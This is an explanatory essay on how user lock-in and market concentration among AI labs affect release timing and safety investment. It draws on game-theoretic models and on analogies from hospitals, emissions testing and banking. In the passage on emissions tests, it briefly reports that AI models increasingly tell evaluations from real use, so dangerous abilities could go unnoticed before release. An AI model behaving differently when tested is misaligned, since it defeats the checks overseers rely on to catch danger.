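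In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading labs at the time, but argue that the market tends toward concentration because economies of scale and scope may reduce the number of competitors. Economies of scope arise because a lab can use one expensive model for many purposes, such as coding, search and customer service. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip toward one provider, and that companies controlling several layers of the industry, such as chips, cloud computing and models, could shut others out.

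In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj put more weight on that second worry. They ask whether a lab can keep its knowledge from rivals and whether rivals can get the other things they need, such as computing infrastructure. If knowledge spreads easily but a few companies control the infrastructure, new labs can learn how to build a good model but still be unable to compete.

A 2026 essay in the *Minnesota Law Review* argues against treating AI as a natural monopoly, and the evidence so far mostly supports this view. The arithmetic above assumes that one model would serve everyone equally well, but programmers favor Claude while most other people prefer ChatGPT. It also assumes that every lab has to spend the same F, but labs that follow the leader can often spend less, and open models now come close to the best closed ones at a fraction of the price. Duplicated training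 costs may also be worth paying if competition leads to better and cheaper models.

The market's growth has also left room for several labs. A study of seven assistants' app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025, summarized on a University of Maryland research page, found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category and took few customers from rivals. This finding is weaker evidence about a mature market, where a lab can grow only by taking customers from other labs.

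But an industry that is far from a natural monopoly can still have room for only a few firms. The number depends on how much each lab earns per customer. At the monthly margin of $4.35 implied by the card study, a lab needs about 190 million paying subscribers to recover $10 billion a year in training costs. If customers were more reluctant to leave and the margin were $10, it would need about 83 million. Low switching costs could therefore make the market more concentrated in the long run, because they leave each lab with less money per customer to pay for its next model.

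The real numbers are less stark because labs don't depend on subscriptions alone. Consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, and business customers provided much of the rest. Investors have also funded models whose costs customers have not yet covered. If investors become less willing to do this, some labs may have to merge or stop training frontier models, which would concentrate the market even though users were free to leave.

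## Does competing for users who will be hard to win back make labs release too early?

If users tend to stay with the assistant they start with, a lab that releases a product a few months before its rival gains customers it may keep for years, so it has a reason to cut testing short. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows when this incentive is strong enough to make two labs release products without testing them first, even though both labs would do better if they tested. It lists switching costs as one source of the early lab's advantage, along with learning from users' data and using AI to build better AI. The paper is theoretical, so it can show how lock-in might lead to rushed releases, but not how often it does.

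### Release now or test first

In the model, two labs have each built a product without knowing whether it is safe. Each can release its product in period 1, or spend that period testing and decide in period 2. A safe product earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a disaster as soon as it goes on sale, and the lab then withdraws it. If both labs are selling, each serves half the market, so it earns half the profit or bears half the cost of a disaster.

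| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a lab's product is unsafe | 0.2 |
| L | The lab's liability for a disaster, where 1 is the profit from serving the whole market for one period | 4.5 |
| δ | Weight of period 2 relative to period 1 | 1 |
| ρ | Correlation of the two products' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) | 0.5 |
| k | Share of the market that the early lab keeps in period 2 if its rival then enters | 0.55, 0.60 or 0.70 |

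If k is 0.5, users split evenly once the rival arrives, and a head start is worth nothing. Lock-in pushes k higher.

Suppose first that tests are perfect, so a lab that waits always finds out whether its product is safe. A lab that releases immediately and has the market to itself can expect to earn, in period 1,

Es = (1 − λ) − λL.

In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The lab would lose money on average, so it would release early only to win customers for period 2.

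A head start helps only if both products are safe. If the lab's own product is unsafe, it sells nothing in period 2 whether it finds out from a test or from a disaster. If only the rival's product is unsafe, the lab has the whole market in period 2 anyway. The chance that both are safe is (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ), or 0.72 in the example. In that case the early lab gets a share of k instead of one half, so its expected gain from pre-empting the rival is

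Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − 1/2).

A lab that releases early while its rival waits bears the whole immediate loss and gains Ep, so its payoff changes by Es + Ep. If the rival also releases early, the two share the market and the lab bears only half the loss. It still gains Ep, because it keeps half the market in period 2 instead of falling to a share of 1 − k, so its payoff changes by Es/2 + Ep.

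When Es is negative, there are therefore three cases. If Ep is greater than |Es|, each lab releases regardless of what it expects the other to do. If Ep is between |Es|/2 and |Es|, each wants to release only if the other does, so they may both release or both wait. If Ep is below |Es|/2, both wait.

| k | Ep | Payoff from releasing alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
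| 0.55 | 0.036 | 0.376 | 0.404 | Both wait |
| 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.412 | 0.368 | Both wait or both release |
| 0.70 | 0.144 | 0.484 | 0.296 | Both release |

Each lab gets a payoff of 0.44 if both wait and 0.39 if both release, whatever the value of k. When k is 0.70, releasing raises a lab's payoff from 0.44 to 0.484 if its rival waits, and from 0.296 to 0.39 if its rival releases. Both labs therefore release, and each gets less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

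There is then a 28% chance that at least one of the products on sale is unsafe, although perfect tests would have caught it. The products, tests and liability are the same in every row of the table, so stronger lock-in alone makes the labs race instead of wait. Better testing cannot prevent this, because a test only helps a lab that waits for the result.

At 0.60, the outcome depends on what each lab expects, and Choi and colleagues attribute an early release in this range to fear of missing out. If each lab could convince the other that it would wait, neither would have a reason to release early. At 0.70, each lab would gain by breaking a promise to wait, so the promise would have to be enforced.

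Similar technology makes a race more likely. If k is 0.64 and the risks are independent, Ep is 0.090 and either outcome is possible. If the risks are perfectly correlated, Ep is 0.112 and both labs release. Under perfect correlation, a lab with a safe product knows that its rival has one too, and will have to compete with it for users.

### When does lock-in change the outcome?

In the example, lock-in makes the labs race because they are already close to the point where they would release early without it. With the same 20% risk and a k of 0.70, lock-in can change the outcome only if L is between 4 and about 5.4. If L is below 4, the immediate gain from an early release outweighs the risk, so both labs would release even if users could switch freely. If L is above about 5.4, both labs wait despite lock-in.

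Lock-in affects the safety of a lab's users differently from the safety of other people. A lab that harms its own users can expect lawsuits and cancellations, so the costs of releasing too early may be high enough that lock-in affects when it releases. If criminals use its model to attack strangers, the lab may pay for little of the damage, so it could release too early with or without lock-in.

The range is wider if period 2 carries more weight. Suppose testing takes three months and the labs expect to earn money from the users they win for another two years. Period 2 is then eight times as long as period 1, and if the labs weight it by length (δ = 8), both release early if k is at least 0.52. But many subscribers leave sooner than that, as OpenAI keeps only about 45% of its new ones for a year. A three-month head start should also lock in fewer users than a one-year head start. The early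 lab's gain is its extra share added up over all the later months, which may be small if that extra share fades quickly.

### Waiting for the other lab to go first

Real tests miss some dangers, so a lab may learn more by watching its rival's release. Suppose tests catch only 80% of unsafe products and the risks are perfectly correlated, so both products are safe or both are unsafe. Let λ be 0.24 and k be 0.55, with the other numbers unchanged. A lab that releases alone gets 0.098, while its rival, which waits, gets 0.342. If both wait, each gets 0.186.

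Neither lab wants to release first, even though their combined payoff would be 0.44 if one did, compared with 0.37 if both waited. The payoff is higher because an early release would stop them from both selling an unsafe product that their tests had missed. Choi and colleagues call this distortion insufficient entry.

Lock-in can correct this by giving one lab a reason to release first. If k rises to 0.70, the lab that releases alone gets 0.212, more than the 0.186 from waiting, so one lab goes first while the other still prefers to watch. The extra users make up for the risk the early lab takes, which both labs learn from. The public also bears that risk, because the early release has a 24% chance of causing a disaster.

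For imperfect tests and partly correlated risks, Choi and colleagues set L at 1 and study products that are more likely than not to be unsafe. When the chance of danger is below two thirds, raising k moves the labs from too little early release to too much. When it is above about 73%, no lab releases early. A lab is unlikely to consider releasing a product this risky, so this part of the analysis is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than for judging real launches.

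### How much should a lab have to pay?

A monopolist can also release too early, because it pays for only part of the harm. But it receives only part of the benefit too. Let D be the total harm from a disaster and C the benefit of a safe product to consumers, both measured in the same units as profit. In the simplest case, with one period and no tests, society gains from a release if (1 − λ)(1 + C) is greater than λD, while the lab gains if 1 − λ is greater than λL. The two conditions are the same when

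L = D/(1 + C).

Choi and colleagues show that this rule also leads a monopolist to release at the right time when it can test first. If consumers gain as much as the lab does (C = 1) and a disaster does 9 units of harm, the rule sets the lab's liability at 4.5. The main example uses the same liability, and two labs with a k of 0.70 still release early. A liability that gives one lab the right incentives can therefore be too low for two labs competing over users who will be hard to win back.

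Making labs pay for all the harm would stop that race. With L at 9, the immediate loss is 1.0, and even a k close to 1 would offset less than half of it. But a lab with no competitor would then wait whenever the risk was above 10%, although society would gain from an immediate release at any risk up to 18%.

The rule would be hard to apply, since a court would have to estimate D and C. Some people in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued chatbots so highly that C may be many times the labs' profit. If so, a lab would pay only a small fraction of the harm, which victims who had never used the product would probably find hard to accept. A lab also can't pay more than it owns, so a very large disaster would cost it less than the rule requires.

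Liability also has to fall on the lab that caused the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms every competitor equally. The cost of the catastrophe then doesn't affect a player's decision about whether to go first, because a player that holds back suffers just as much if a competitor causes it. The possibility of a disaster that would ruin every lab may therefore slow labs down less than a smaller penalty that each could avoid by waiting.

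### Would more realistic assumptions change the result?

The model has only two labs, so it cannot show how more rivals would affect the race, though *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety toward speed. In the model, the labs also decide only once whether to release early, whereas real labs watch each other for years and can respond.

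*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either outcome is possible.

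For example, suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms develop at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Slowing down to match it would reduce their profit growth by 5 percentage points. Both are better off racing unless it brings a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 5% a year. Above that level, both firms can keep to the slower pace, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to respond. But if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before the rival notices. The model has no lock-in, so a firm that falls behind can recover its profits by catching up. If it lost customers for good, firms would probably be more tempted to speed up.

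The effect of lock-in does not depend on labs having only two release dates to choose from. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models labs that can release at any moment while their products steadily improve. Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is the best possible, and the labs discount future profit by 10% a year. Under Qi's formulas, a single lab would release after 29 months, at 91% of full quality. With two labs, the first release comes after about 13 months if the early lab's share is 0.55, 9 months if it is 0.60, and 5 months if it is 0.70. The model exaggerates the size of the effect, because users stay with the early product even when it has reached only a third of its potential quality.

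Labs can also choose an option between a full release and no release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds a limited pre-release, which gives a new model to people defending computer systems while attackers still have only the previous one. The benefit depends on how much more capable the new model is than the one it replaces. A limited release may also reduce the commercial cost of waiting, because the lab's first customers can start building on the model before the public gets it.

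The model's results depend heavily on whether a lab can withdraw an unsafe product. If it couldn't, and had to pay for the damage again in period 2, releasing alone would cost it another 0.9 in the main example, and neither lab would race. But if the first disaster bankrupted the lab, other people would bear the later damage, and the lab would have no reason to take it into account. A lab that sells access to an AI model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did when it disabled two models in June 2026, but a lab that publishes the model's parameters can't recall the copies.

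Lock-in also makes withdrawal harder. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Claude, and some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Choi and colleagues treat the early lab's share and the ease of withdrawal as separate, but the habits and integrations that keep users with a lab also make it hard for them to give up a product that turns out to be dangerous.

The model also holds k fixed. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, a study of 34 categories of consumer goods, found that pioneers kept a larger market share the longer they had been alone in the market, and that competition slowly eroded their advantage. Taboga argues that customers can overcome switching costs, particularly when a rival offers much better performance for the money.

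Labs can influence k. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a business learns how to adapt the particular model it uses, so staying with that model becomes cheaper the more the business uses it. If the lab discloses more about how its model works, the business can apply some of what it has learned to a rival's model. A lab that keeps its model closed, or makes chat histories hard to export, increases the reward for releasing first.

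A larger share doesn't always bring more profit, though. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* found that companies that were first to market gained share but on average made less profit in the long run, because their costs were higher. Price competition also makes each user less valuable. If it cut profit per user by 40% whenever both labs were selling, Ep at a k of 0.70 would fall from 0.144 to 0.086, and the labs in the main example would wait. But Choi and colleagues find that when tests are imperfect, a small fall in profit can make a race to the bottom more common. The fall slightly weakens each lab's incentive to release early, but it reduces the labs' combined benefit from early release by more, so there are more cases where they race although both would gain by waiting.

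In the model, the only thing labs do after users are locked in is withdraw unsafe products. A real lab also has to decide how carefully to test its next AI system, whether to keep funding safety research, and how to treat the data it has collected. Switching costs encourage a lab to rush while it is recruiting users, but they could allow it to be patient once it has them. Since a large lab is recruiting new users while it serves existing ones, the model can't show which effect is stronger.

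### How could anyone measure k?

Nobody seems to have estimated k for AI assistants, but research on other products gives a rough starting point. *Order of Market Entry* reviews studies of packaged goods and ulcer drugs in which a later brand's share, divided by the pioneer's, was about one over the square root of its place in the order of entry. By that formula, the second brand's share is about 0.71 times the pioneer's. With only two brands, the pioneer would have 1/1.71, or about 59% of the market. In the main example, a k of 0.59 gives an Ep of about 0.06, so the labs might both wait or both release.

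ChatGPT's lead is larger. Among people in Zou's survey who mainly used either ChatGPT or Gemini, 70% used ChatGPT. But that figure also reflects ChatGPT's fame and how good people think it is, so it does not measure what OpenAI gained by being early. Surveys of current users do not measure this either. Awan and colleagues warn that long-standing ChatGPT users may seem satisfied partly because the dissatisfied ones have already left.

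The relevant advantage is also narrower than being first with a chatbot. A lab deciding whether to spend three more months on testing needs to know how many users it would lose for good if a rival released a similar model in the meantime. In the closest evidence available, a study of usage on OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026) found that most groups of users moved on quickly, but some stayed with the first model that could do a job they needed, even after newer ones came out. This suggests that k is close to 0.5 for a routine upgrade and higher for a model that makes a new kind of work possible. But they may also have stayed because the model was still the best for that job.

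*Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* shows how to separate some of these causes. It related the market shares of 82 brands in 24 product categories to order of entry, the time between entries, advertising, and how well each product suited buyers. A similar study of AI could treat each new capability, such as voice conversation or a coding agent, as a separate category. For each capability, it would need each lab's release date, test scores and prices at the time, advertising spending, and anonymous records of which assistant people used before and after a rival caught up.

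It would also help to compare people who started using the capability while only one lab offered it with people who started after a rival had matched it. If 70% of the early group and 55% of the later group used the first lab's product a year later, the 15-point difference would be a rough estimate of the head start's effect. That estimate would be too high if the early group already liked the lab more than the later group did.

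To measure how much of k comes from switching costs, researchers need events that changed those costs without changing the products. Google's import tool is a good candidate because Google did not initially launch it in most of Europe. If people with long ChatGPT histories became more likely to move to Gemini where the tool was available, but not elsewhere, the difference would show how much the effort of moving had held them back.

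## Does a dominant lab have more or less reason to invest in safety?

A lab that has most of the users risks less by waiting, and it usually has more money for testing than its smaller rivals. But its users find it hard to leave, so it has less to fear from disappointing them. Economic models and evidence from older industries suggest that dominance tends to weaken a lab's reasons to protect its own users. It can strengthen the lab's reasons to protect everyone else, but only if the lab would face consequences for harming them.

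### Why more labs can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, makes the most direct case for concentration. It models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk that its system causes a catastrophe. Labs in this model decide how carefully to build their systems, whereas labs in the race that Choi and colleagues describe decide when to sell a finished product.

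If the same total resources belong to more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. A much simpler example shows why. Suppose that being first with a safe system is worth 1 to a lab, and that a catastrophe costs every lab 2, whoever causes it. The winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability

p = 0.2 + 0.8a,

where a is the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. A lab's chance of being first is its share of all the money that the labs spend on speed. With N equal labs, each lab's best choice, given that the others choose the same, is

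a = (N − 1)/(4N − 1).

| Number of labs | Share spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Average value to a lab of being first | Average value if a rival is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 31% | 0.06 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 18% | 35% | −0.04 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 21% | 37% | −0.11 | −0.74 |
| 10 | 23% | 38% | −0.15 | −0.77 |

Being first is worth slightly more than zero on average when two labs compete, and less than zero when three or more do. Labs still race in the latter case because a rival being first would be much worse for them. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find such a critical number of firms in their own model, which also accounts for how soon AGI arrives. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt these firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the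 one that wins."

A lab that can bind itself to go slowly may benefit even if its rival makes no promise. In the two-lab example, each lab expects a result of −0.29. If one commits to spending only 5% on speed, the other's best response is to cut its share from 14% to about 9%. The first lab then expects −0.26 and the second −0.05, so both are better off, though the one that made no promise gains more. This may be why some labs ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race, since a rule that slows everyone would spare each lab from having to go first.

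Lock-in could affect safety through the profits it brings. In the researchers' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below a critical level, but more dangerous when it is above that level. Profits from locked-in subscribers might therefore fund more safety work in an industry with two or three labs, but faster, riskier development in a crowded one.

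The assistant market can become more concentrated while the number of labs in the race stays the same. ChatGPT leads the assistant market, but OpenAI still has to race against Google, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese labs. If lock-in kept users with ChatGPT while investors continued to fund the other labs, OpenAI would be more dominant but under no less pressure to rush. In this model, lock-in reduces that pressure only if it leads some labs to give up or merge.

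The labs also have to believe in the danger. In the example, a lab that thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible sees little reason to spend on safety, even if it has only one rival.

### What a large lab has to lose

Size gives a lab another reason to invest, because a safeguard often costs about the same to develop however many people use it. Suppose a way of stopping criminals from hijacking users' agents costs $50 million to develop. Without it, hijackings cost a lab an average of 20 cents per user each year in refunds, legal claims and cancellations. A lab with 1 billion users would save $200 million a year and recover the cost in three months. A lab with 100 million users would save $20 million a year and need two and a half years.

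If half of those 20 cents came from cancellations and lock-in ended cancellations, the larger lab would still save $100 million. It would skip the safeguard only if it expected the remaining costs to fall soon or if the safeguard were much more expensive. Scale can therefore outweigh the loss of customer pressure for harms that lead to refunds or lawsuits. Scale helps less with harms that only annoy users, such as flattery, because most of their cost to the lab comes from cancellations.

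People often add that a dominant lab has more reputation and future profit to protect. This gives it more reason to invest in safety if a disaster would lead a court or regulator to close the lab, or would drive away its business customers. But lock-in both increases the lab's future profits and makes them safer, since a scandal puts little profit at risk if captive users stay.

### Careful users may have the least influence

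Michael Spence explained in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) how a monopolist chooses the quality of its product. If quality rises slightly and the number of customers stays the same, the firm can raise its price for everyone by the amount that the customer closest to leaving would pay for the improvement. Society gains the sum of what each customer would pay for it. The firm therefore provides too little quality, for a given number of customers, when its average customer values the improvement more than the customer closest to leaving does.

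Suppose a lab has 10 million subscribers, and keeping their conversations in a more secure system would cost $2 a month per subscriber. Eight million would pay $4 a month more for this. The other 2 million would pay only 50 cents more, and would cancel if the price rose further. The improvement is worth $3.30 a month to the average subscriber, but a lab that wants to keep all 10 million can raise its price by only 50 cents, so it doesn't make the improvement.

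The result reverses if the customers who are close to leaving care most about quality. But switching assistants takes more work for careful customers than for careless ones, because careful customers check a replacement before they rely on it. A lab that wants to prevent cancellations will therefore give more weight to what careless customers want.

Spence's problem remains when there are several labs, because each also tries to attract the customers most willing to switch. But a rival can offer a more secure system at a higher price to the 8 million customers who want it. If switching is too difficult for them, the rival can't attract them, and the dominant lab has no reason to respond.

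This reasoning doesn't cover third-party safety, because a subscriber gains little from safeguards that protect strangers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) documents criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images of real people, and reports growing evidence of its use in cyberattacks. The victims are usually not the customers. There is also little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are, and a customer who cared about them would have trouble finding out which lab's model had contributed most.

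Labs do take some of these harms seriously without such pressure. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But most risk management was still voluntary at the time of the report, so a lab that saw no benefit in it could usually do less.

### When everyone depends on one model

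Even a careful dominant lab creates a danger that a smaller lab doesn't. If most hospitals, banks and government offices use the same model, that model is a single point of failure, and one flaw in it can affect them all at once.

Suppose each model has a 5% chance each year of a flaw so serious that its lab has to withdraw it for a week. If everyone uses one model, there is a 5% chance that everyone loses service. If four models each have a quarter of the users, and their flaws are independent, the average user still has a 5% chance of losing service, but the chance that all four models fail during the year is 1 in 160,000. An outage does more damage when it affects everyone. For example, a hospital whose assistant fails can borrow help from a neighboring hospital only if that hospital's assistant still works.

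Real models are less independent than that. Labs use similar methods and training data, so the same trick may work on several models. Dividing users among labs gives less protection if the labs' products fail in the same way.

A dangerous model is also harder to withdraw when the public depends on it. If one lab supplied nearly everyone, its executives and the government would know that switching off a faulty model would stop work across the country, so they might leave it running longer while they looked for a fix.

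Although a diversity of models protects the people who depend on AI, it can make misuse easier. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model with weak safeguards. If each of four models has an independent 5% chance of weak safeguards, the chance that at least one has them is 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single model.

### Safety when other businesses build on the model

Many people use a lab's model through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies who pays for safety in such cases. In the paper, one lab supplies a model to several competing firms. Using the model lowers the firms' costs but also causes accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Accidents cost the firm money through fines or a worse reputation, and more safety training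 makes them rarer.

The lab first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Tsoy assumes that the lab bears none of the accident costs directly, so it benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. To the firm this is a gain, but for the industry as a whole it only moves sales from one company to another. Tsoy's formulas show how much stronger this makes the firm's incentive. The benefit that it gets from lower accident costs, divided by the benefit that counts for total industry profit, is

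(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms and a γ of 0.8, the ratio is about 3.7. If accidents fall in proportion to the amount of safety training, each firm then aims for almost twice as much training as the industry would choose.

More competitors do not always mean more safety, though. They also reduce each firm's sales and profit, so each has less to gain from preventing accidents. With the same γ, going from two firms to five reduces the training each firm aims for by about 20%, but this is still more than would be best for their joint profit.

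The lab may spend too little. Suppose extra training would cost it $2 million and save each of five travel agencies $1 million. If the lab can obtain 30% of that saving through higher fees, it would earn only $1.5 million, so it doesn't do the training, although the agencies would save $5 million in total. With ten agencies, it would earn $3 million and do the training. In Tsoy's model, the lab's investment also rises with the number of firms it supplies and with its bargaining power, and a dominant lab usually supplies more firms and has more bargaining power.

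Tsoy's paper doesn't show that competition between labs makes them safer, because the competitors in its main model are travel agencies that all buy from one lab. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and studies smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. A travel agency has a clear reason to prevent bad advice to its own customers, but little reason to pay for protection against a cyberattack on somebody else.

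### Did competition save patients' lives?

English hospitals provide one of the best tests of how competition affects quality when customers bear the harm. Before 2006, doctors in the National Health Service mostly sent patients to a local hospital. A reform that year required them to offer patients at least five hospitals, and patients could compare waiting times online. The government paid hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis, so they could not compete on price. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) describes a study of the results by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper.

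The researchers compared hospitals that had many neighbors with isolated ones, which faced little competition after the reform. Heart attack patients' 30-day survival rate was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. There was a similar gap in deaths from all causes, and the hospitals with more competition did not spend detectably more. They valued the improvement at about $479 million a year. By 2007, patients who could choose had begun to favor hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better heart attack survival.

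But ambulance crews usually decide where heart attack patients go. Hospitals compete mainly for patients having planned operations, so the study assumes that competition for those patients improved how whole hospitals worked. This fits a survey of English hospitals, which found better management where there was more competition.

*Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found the opposite for some planned operations. After the same reform, hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements, and patients waited longer for them. The likely reason is that the fixed price did not cover the cost well, so hospitals lost money on these operations and had no reason to attract more patients for them.

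AI labs may be in a similar position with free users. A lab wants to attract them if enough will later subscribe or watch advertising, but if they never become profitable, competition gives it little reason to make its assistant safer for them. The hospital studies also concern a service with published survival rates, but labs publish nothing comparable for their assistants. It isn't clear that users could judge safety well without such data.

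### When customers want the rules broken

Car emissions testing stations have the opposite incentive to hospitals, because a lenient test benefits the customer while other people breathe the exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test. Most stations also repaired cars, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return for the next year's test, so a station could keep repair customers by passing polluting cars.

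For each station, the researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles. They compared pass rates after adjusting for the neighborhood and each car's mileage, age, make and model. The average car passed 93% of the time.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each additional rival nearby, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996–2000, which were easier to pass fraudulently | +0.25 |
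| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Cars other than luxury cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |

These effects are small but not trivial. Bennett and colleagues estimate that one more rival leads a station to pass about one in 100 of the cars that should fail. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby, which suggests that the cause is competition for customers rather than something about crowded neighborhoods.

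The results for luxury cars are the most relevant to lock-in. Owners of these cars were less likely to switch testing stations, and stations facing more rivals did not test their cars more leniently. Stations had less reason to cheat for customers who seldom switched, so a little lock-in probably reduced air pollution in this market.

New stations reacted to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. The new stations had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting the price. A small AI lab may be similarly tempted to attract users by refusing fewer requests than the market leader does, since users notice a refusal immediately, just as drivers notice a failed test.

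Later research found similar behavior elsewhere. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. Stations facing more competition were again more lenient, although Sweden had designed its system to prevent this. Roadworthiness tests protect drivers as well as other people, so customers may welcome leniency even when they bear part of the risk. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that used emissions from cars in use, because Volkswagen's software could recognize a laboratory test. Manufacturers facing fiercer competition cheated more.

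In New York, additional rivals made no difference to tests of cars built from 2001 onward, for which the rules left mechanics less room to pretend that a fault had gone away. If a safety rule is hard to evade, the number of firms that have to follow it may not matter much. AI tests are not yet that reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Volkswagen's software did, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

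### Do protected banks take fewer risks?

Banking offers a test of the claim that a dominant firm is careful because it has more to lose. A bank's charter value is the future profit that depends on its charter, or license to operate. Suppose a bank can make risky loans that have a 50% chance of earning it an extra $30 million and a 50% chance of bankrupting it. If its charter value is $50 million, its expected gain is $15 million and its expected loss is $25 million, so it doesn't make the loans. If new competitors reduce its charter value to $20 million, its expected loss falls to $10 million, so it makes them.

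Its depositors have little reason to object, because deposit insurance repays them if the bank fails. In the United States, banks paid a fixed rate for this insurance however much risk they took. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) proposes that falling charter values explain why this system worked well for decades and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, Keeley found that as competition reduced charter values, banks made riskier investments and held less capital to absorb losses.

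John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò challenged this reasoning in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). A bank with few competitors charges higher interest on its loans. Its borrowers then need higher returns to make a profit, so they choose riskier projects, and more of them default. In their theory, more competition can therefore make banks safer.

Both arguments could apply to an AI lab. A lab with secure future profits has a reason to avoid a disaster that would end them. But if it charges high prices to businesses that build products on its AI model, their margins shrink, and in Tsoy's model firms with higher costs spend less on preventing accidents. The lab might become more cautious about its own AI model while making the products built on it less safe.

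Profits also help a firm survive its mistakes, which is different from making fewer of them. A bank with plenty of capital can lend carelessly for years without failing, and a rich lab could pay damages that would bankrupt a small one.

The comparison with banks is weakest on the penalty for failure. A bank that fails loses its charter, but a lab whose model helps a criminal attack a power company may lose nothing unless the victims can sue, regulators act, or customers care. If the lab would lose nothing, even large future profits give it no reason to prevent the attack.

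### Who sees the harm, and who bears it?

These studies disagree about whether competition improves safety, but much of the disagreement follows from who is at risk and what the customer wants.

| Case | Who bears the harm | What attracts or keeps customers | Effect of more competition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack care in England | Patients | Short waits and a good record | Better |
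| Hip and knee replacements in England | Patients | The same, but hospitals lose money on them | Worse |
| Emissions tests in New York | Mostly people other than the car's owner | A pass | Worse |
| Roadworthiness tests in Sweden | The car's owner and other road users | A pass | Worse |
| Large American banks | Mostly the deposit insurer | Good interest rates and insured deposits | Worse in Keeley's data, but better in Boyd and De Nicolò's theory |

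Competition helped most clearly where patients bore the harm, had some information about quality, and brought revenue to the provider they chose. Among AI harms, leaked conversations and destructive agent errors come closest to this case, especially for business customers, who can run their own tests and take large contracts elsewhere. Lock-in is likely to do the most damage here because it weakens competitive pressure that would otherwise improve safety.

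Protection against misuse is closer to the emissions test. Customers benefit when a model refuses less, but other people are harmed when criminals get the same help. A dominant lab can refuse some requests without losing many users, just as the New York stations could fail luxury cars without losing those customers. But the stations also had a legal duty to fail polluting cars, and the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoking 66 licenses and suspending another 109. Without comparable rules, a dominant AI lab may be able to refuse dangerous requests but still decide that identifying them isn't worth paying for.

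The stakes are also higher for a lab than for a garage. A lenient mechanic lets one more polluting car onto the road, whereas a lab that weakens a safeguard does so for everyone who uses the model. This scale makes a serious accident more likely to attract attention and punishment, which should make a large lab more careful than a garage. But it also means that punishment after the damage may be too late.

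A dominant lab's caution also can't protect outsiders by itself. If ChatGPT refuses to help with an attack, a criminal can try a smaller lab that wants new users, or download an open-weight model. The market leader's safeguards help when its model is much more capable than those alternatives. Once a less careful competitor matches that capability, the leader may have little effect on criminals even if it keeps most ordinary users.

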